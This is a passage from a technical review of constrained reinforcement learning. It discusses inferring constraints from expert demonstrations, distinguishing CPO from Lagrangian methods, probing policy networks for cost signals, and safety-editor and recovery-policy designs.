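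They also prove that, with an entropy bonus, a reward transfers to every budget and all slightly different transition probabilities only if the observer has identified that reward up to an added constant. A single expert's behavior generally isn't enough to do this unless the observer has already narrowed down the possible rewards, as in the 20-cell version.

### What several tasks add

Experts who pursue different goals under the same rule provide better evidence. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. A detour on one trip could reflect a preference for the other road, but a shared rule becomes more plausible if cars with ten different destinations all avoid the same block.

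Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze whose walls the ant could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. They had experts for ten tasks with different starting points and goals. A network trained on one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, because it treated places the expert hadn't visited as forbidden. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

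One theoretical result gives conditions under which expert behavior determines the cost function up to scale. There must be as many distinct optimal experts as state-action pairs, which is 144 for a 36-cell grid with four actions. Every expert must use the full cost allowance, and no expert's visit frequencies may be a mixture of the others'. With discounted costs, these conditions are not enough, because shaping terms that average to zero over the starting states change no policy's total cost. Observing more experts in the same environment therefore cannot rule these terms out.

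Kim and colleagues consider full identification too strong a goal. A second theorem applies when tasks are drawn at random from one distribution, the rewards are known, and the experts meet the constraint on average. With enough tasks and training, the learned constraint leads to policies that are, on average, nearly as safe and as rewarding as the experts' on new tasks from the same distribution.

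Their method also allows a different weight for each task. In the one-state problem, agents trained with prizes of 1 and 10 under the same budget would both pick A 25% of the time. The penalty weights that produce this behavior are 1.11 and 10.11, so no single weight fits both agents. This comparison extends the reward-rescaling test to several tasks, and it works on frozen policies if the auditor knows their rewards.

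A learner can still choose a safe policy when the rewards are unknown. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) build a set of safe policies by mixing the visit frequencies of the demonstrations. If every demonstrated policy has a cost below 25, so does every mixture. They report that IRL-based methods often learned unsafe policies. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to such mixtures can only repeat what the experts did, which may be a poor solution to a new task. Another drawback for the auditor is that the method shows which behavior is safe but not why the experts avoided everything else.

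A constraint inferred from many tasks may still not be the rule the designers wrote. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), constraint inference recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop is in this set before it hits anything. With better brakes, the same position and speed could be safe. The inferred constraint therefore combines the original rule with the abilities of the agents that followed it, and observing the same car on several tasks would not separate the two.

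### Telling CPO from PPO-Lagrangian

None of these tests distinguishes CPO from PPO-Lagrangian if both reach the constrained optimum. Both algorithms would respond the same way to every change in the table of retraining results, and their policies would have the same costs across many tasks. In practice, trained networks don't reach the optimum, so a classifier trained on enough labeled examples might learn to recognize each algorithm's typical errors. But those errors could come from the optimizer, which also differs between the two, rather than from the role of the cost.

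The agents would differ visibly during learning. Suppose someone multiplies the reward by 10 and resumes training from the saved policy, with the stored weight of 1.11 and a step size of 0.01. A PPO-Lagrangian agent that quickly adapts to each weight would soon pick A almost every time, which exceeds the budget by 0.75 and raises the weight by 0.0075 per update. The weight would need about 1,200 updates to reach 10 and bring the agent back within budget. CPO, with exact estimates, would compute a weight of 10.11 in its first update and keep picking A 25% of the time.

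## What the policy network could retain about the cost

An auditor with access to the policy network can examine its parameters and activations as well as the agent's behavior. Two agents that act alike may have different parameters and produce different activations on the same input. Whether those differences could reveal the role of the cost depends on what the network retains from training.

### Where reward and cost merge

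PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and PCPO all start an update with a reward advantage and a cost advantage for each action, but combine the two at different points.

| Method | Last separate quantities | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Two advantages for each recorded action | One summed advantage, from which the algorithm computes a gradient |
| CPO | Two gradients, $g$ and $a$ | One step along $H^{-1}(g-\lambda a)$ |
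| PCPO | A reward step and a correction | The sum of the two parameter changes |

Combining the signals later, as CPO and PCPO do, gives the network no extra information about the cost. For the same $\lambda$, subtracting before or after taking the gradient gives the same result. PCPO's intermediate policy is only a step in the calculation and never acts in the environment.

In every case, the policy network receives only a change to its parameters. If the reward raises a parameter by 0.03 and the cost lowers it by 0.01, the network stores an increase of 0.02. A reward that raised it by 0.02, with no effect from the cost, would leave the same number. After $K$ ordinary CPO updates, the parameters are

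$$\theta_K=\theta_0+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{1}{\kappa_k}H_k^{-1}(g_k-\lambda_k a_k).$$

The final network retains only the total of the separate terms, but someone who had saved every batch and every intermediate policy could recompute each one.

The multiplier $\lambda$ carries very little information about individual situations because it is one number for a whole batch. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried adding warnings from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, such as a car about to crash. They averaged these scores over each training epoch and added the average to PPO-Lagrangian's rule for $\lambda$. Averaging discards the order of events, so the policy could not have learned from $\lambda$ which moment was dangerous, even if the warnings had been perfect. In a race-car task, the added term had a negligible effect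 on $\lambda$, and the scores didn't rise in the 40 steps before a collision. The policy gets information about particular states through the cost advantages, because the cost critic can link a collision to the states that led to it.

Developers usually discard both critics after training. The cost critic explicitly predicts future cost, but keeping it wouldn't answer the auditor's question, because both families of methods train one. If the policy shares layers with the critics, those layers stay in the deployed network. Training has shaped them partly to predict cost, so they would retain some of the cost signal in both families.

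### Why training might leave a trace

The cost does not affect the direction or length of a CPO or PCPO step that would stay within the budget. Suppose a policy has a cost of 5 under a budget of 25, and the next reward step would add 3. CPO takes the same step whether the hazards are on the robot's left or right. A Lagrangian method with a penalty weight of 0.5 would already be making the robot less likely to move toward them. A robot could therefore learn to run first and avoid hazards later under CPO, but learn both together under the Lagrangian method.

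How long this difference lasts depends on the settings. With a step size of 0.01 and a cost 20 below the budget, a penalty weight of 0.5 falls to zero in three updates, and the cost then no longer affects the Lagrangian method's policy updates either. A starting weight of 1,000 would take 5,000 updates to reach zero. The difference can also reverse, because a CPO policy that starts far over budget is trained only to reduce cost until it can meet the limit.

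Early differences can persist because training a neural network is a nonconvex problem with many possible end points. A robot that learned to run before it learned to avoid hazards might end up passing a hazard on the left, while another robot might end up passing it on the right. If both routes have the same return and cost, neither quantity favors moving either robot to the other route in later updates.

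In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) recorded how the order of learning varied between methods in a navigation task. They ran policies saved at 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of training, 100 times each on one map. A Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic avoided the obstacles after 10% of training, but it stayed in a small area and took a long time to find the goal. PPO-Lagrangian still hit obstacles at 50%. Both methods are Lagrangian, so whether a policy learns caution early or late does not show which family of methods trained it. Yu and colleagues left out CPO and PCPO because second-order updates were impractical for their larger networks.

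### Why a trace could be missing or ambiguous

Most CPO steps equal a Lagrangian step with the right penalty weight $\lambda$. Suppose an engineer records every $\lambda$ that CPO computes, then trains a second agent with TRPO on the summed advantage, using the recorded values as a fixed schedule. If the second agent has the same starting network, data and step lengths, and takes cost-only steps wherever CPO did, it ends up with the same parameters, apart from small numerical differences. No test of the final network could therefore show whether the algorithm computed $\lambda$ from a cost budget or read it from a list.

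A statistical difference would still be possible, because an ordinary Lagrangian run follows a different schedule, but training might erase that difference. *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (2020) describes a small experiment in which two networks learned to reproduce a sine curve from different random starts, with different batch sizes and learning rates. Their outputs had no measurable similarity before training but were 98% similar afterward, and their internal representations had also become highly similar. This result may not carry over to a robot that has several equally good routes, because a sine curve has only one correct answer.

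Showing that a policy network encodes the cost would be easier than showing how the network uses it, and much less informative. In the Circle task, the cost depends only on whether the robot is outside the strip. The network needs the robot's position to follow the circle, so an auditor could probably work out the cost even from a network trained on reward alone. Hazards can also affect reward directly. If hitting a pillar slows the robot down, an agent trained without a cost signal can still earn more reward by detecting pillars.

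A representation learned from the cost signal would still not show that the cost had acted as a boundary. Both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO have to make the policy distinguish high-cost actions from low-cost ones, but neither has to make it encode the budget, which limits only the average cost. Because the same $\lambda$ applies to every state, the policy also has no particular level of danger at which it should suddenly change its behavior.

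### What probing studies have found

Researchers often look for information inside a network by training a probe, a simple model that predicts some quantity from the network's activations. No published study appears to have compared the internal representations of CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian policies, with probes or by other means. Studies of other agents show how such a comparison might turn out and what could go wrong.

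*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) provides the best evidence that the training algorithm can affect a network's internal representations. Halvagal and colleagues trained two networks to solve the same maze, one with PPO and one as a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. The networks had the same layers except at the output. For every pair of positions in the maze, the researchers measured how similar each network's activations were.

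The DQN network gave similar activations to positions that were equivalent under the maze's symmetries, while the PPO network did so for positions with the same best action. These groupings barely overlap, since only 5% of pairs that share a best action are also symmetric. A third method, which learns values like DQN but collects data like PPO, grouped positions as DQN did. The difference therefore more likely came from the learning objective than from how the data was collected.

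CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are much more alike than DQN and PPO. Both adjust the policy directly using advantages, so the maze result gives little reason to expect a large difference between them. If both methods produce networks organized mainly by action, two agents that behave alike could also have similar internal representations. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports something similar for a language-model policy that reasons in text before deciding. In the base policy and in two versions trained with different rewards, probes could barely read the decision at any layer before the reasoning, but could read it by roughly layer 16 to 20 afterward. The two rewards did not produce different behavior, so this test could not show what happens to the representations when behavior changes.

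The optimizer could also produce a difference unrelated to the budget. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer a hidden machine into a winning state. In one task, the agent wins if a sequence contains an even number of 1s, but it chooses only about half the symbols, so it has to keep track of the count. Allchin used a probe to predict from the network whether the count was currently even. The probe was more accurate than always guessing the more common answer by 2 percentage points with A2C, a simple policy-gradient method, and by 20 points, averaged over five runs, with PPO and the same way of assigning credit. Comparing CPO with PPO-Lagrangian would mix an effect like this with the effect of the constraint, which is another reason to pair CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian instead.

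Allchin also checked whether the network could have held the information. The same type of recurrent network tracked the hidden state perfectly when trained directly on the correct answers. Yet in a wider test on 103 machines in which no symbol merges two states into one, agents trained by reward failed the state probe on 86. If a probe found no cost signal in a safe policy, researchers would need to run the same check before blaming the constrained algorithm.

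A probe can look accurate because the agent stays in a few states, as Allchin warns, and a cautious robot rarely visits dangerous states. The probes would therefore have to use the same set of recorded situations for every agent, including hazards that the safer agents avoid.

A probe can succeed by reading something other than its target. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), probes recovered the predicted value of a position in a puzzle game, probably by using the number of squares the agent was about to step on, which almost determines the value. A cost probe could similarly succeed by reading the distance to the nearest obstacle.

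To find out whether a network uses the information it encodes, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's behavior changes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot models that take images and language, distinguishes between decodable information and information the network uses. A probe that predicts a quantity on new data shows that the quantity is decodable. The stronger test is to shift the activations until the probe gives a different value, then check whether the robot's actions change to match. If shifting the activations toward higher predicted danger made a policy slow down, the policy would be using that signal, but a policy trained with a fixed penalty could respond the same way.

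Researchers have intervened on policies with safety requirements, though not to compare constrained training methods. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) examined a simulated taxi under two requirements, completing one job and completing two. The groups of neurons involved in each overlapped by about 97%. Cutting the connections from the inputs for the passenger's destination and the number of finished jobs reduced the chance of completing two jobs to 25%. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) removed connections from policies trained with deep Q-learning. In the taxi task, the effect on safety did not consistently depend on which layer the connections were removed from. These results show no sign of a separate safety region, but a requirement to finish taxi jobs is quite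 different from a cost that competes with reward.

### Policies with a multiplier or a running cost as input

Some designs keep information about the constraint outside the policy's parameters, where an auditor can inspect it directly. For example, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a policy that takes the multipliers as an input. During training, the required times in each region only subtract a constant from the weighted reward, so they don't affect which policy is best. They affect the policy's behavior after training, through the rule that updates the multipliers.

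An operator could raise one region's requirement from 20% to 25% of the agent's time without retraining the network, as long as the new combination of requirements is achievable and the network has learned to respond to the resulting multipliers. In the small monitoring task, the policy switched during the 10-step rollout in which the multiplier passed the critical value of 1, without the long delay of the ordinary Lagrangian method. The network has trained only on weighted sums, and the complete system enforces the requirements because the multipliers keep changing.

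*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the policy the cost it has accumulated so far in the episode. The reward stays unchanged while this total is within the limit. If the total passes the limit, the agent receives a penalty of $\lambda$ times the whole cost of the episode. With a limit of 10 and a $\lambda$ of 2, an episode with a cost of 9 has no penalty and one with a cost of 11 has a penalty of 22.

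An auditor can test this kind of policy without retraining it by placing the agent in the same situation twice, once with an accumulated cost of 2 and once with 9. The agent should take fewer risks in the second case, because one more costly step could trigger the large penalty. An ordinary CPO policy cannot react to the difference, since it doesn't receive the running total. An agent trained on a penalty could therefore have the clearest internal sign of a boundary. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough $\lambda$ keeps the optimal policy's average cost within the limit, and that an infinite $\lambda$ keeps every episode within it.

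### Separate networks for safety

A separate network can also handle safety. In SEditor, the method of Yu and colleagues, one policy proposes an action to earn reward, and a second policy edits it to reduce cost. If the first proposes a motor command of 0.8 and the second outputs an edit of −0.5, the robot carries out $0.8+2\times(-0.5)=-0.2$. The factor of 2 lets the second policy override any proposal. Comparing the commands before and after the edit shows where the second policy intervenes.

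Even with separate networks, the editor is trained to weigh expected future cost against the reward lost by editing, so the cost is not a hard limit. Whenever an edit lowers the expected reward, the editor's objective is equivalent to reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ rises and falls with violations. The first policy also adapts to the editor during training, so its proposals don't show what an unconstrained agent would do.

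Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 14 tasks, with nine runs each and a limit of one violation per 2,000 steps. They scored each agent by its task performance relative to an unconstrained agent, and reduced the score proportionally if the agent exceeded the limit. SEditor averaged 1.10, while a single Lagrangian policy with a network twice the usual size averaged 0.67, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain SEditor's advantage.

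*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) keeps a safety critic in use after training. It trains one policy for the task and a recovery policy to escape danger. Before each action, the critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Lowering the threshold makes the recovery policy take over sooner, without further training.

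To train the task policy, the algorithm records the action that policy proposed, even when the recovery policy replaced it. The task policy then learns what happens after its proposals when the recovery policy can intervene. Without this relabeling, the agent rarely succeeded at a task where a robot had to lift a block without toppling others. But relabeling can also make a reckless proposal look harmless if the recovery policy always prevents the damage, so the task policy could be dangerous if deployed alone.

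Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the same pretrained safety critic to several methods, including Recovery RL and a Lagrangian method, and trained all the task policies with the same base algorithm. The Lagrangian method added the critic's estimate to the training objective, while Recovery RL used it to decide which policy should act. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL had 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. In an obstacle-avoidance task on a real surgical robot, with three runs per method, it had 3 times as many. This is good evidence for using a safety critic to override actions, but it doesn't apply to CPO, which uses its cost critic only in training.

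*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2024) builds the constraints into the policy itself. The policy passes each action through a series of transformations, each of which enforces one constraint. An auditor can identify which transformation enforces a given rule, because the designers constructed each one from their knowledge of the task. The method handles limits that apply at every moment, such as staying out of a forbidden area, rather than a budget for the average cost of an episode.
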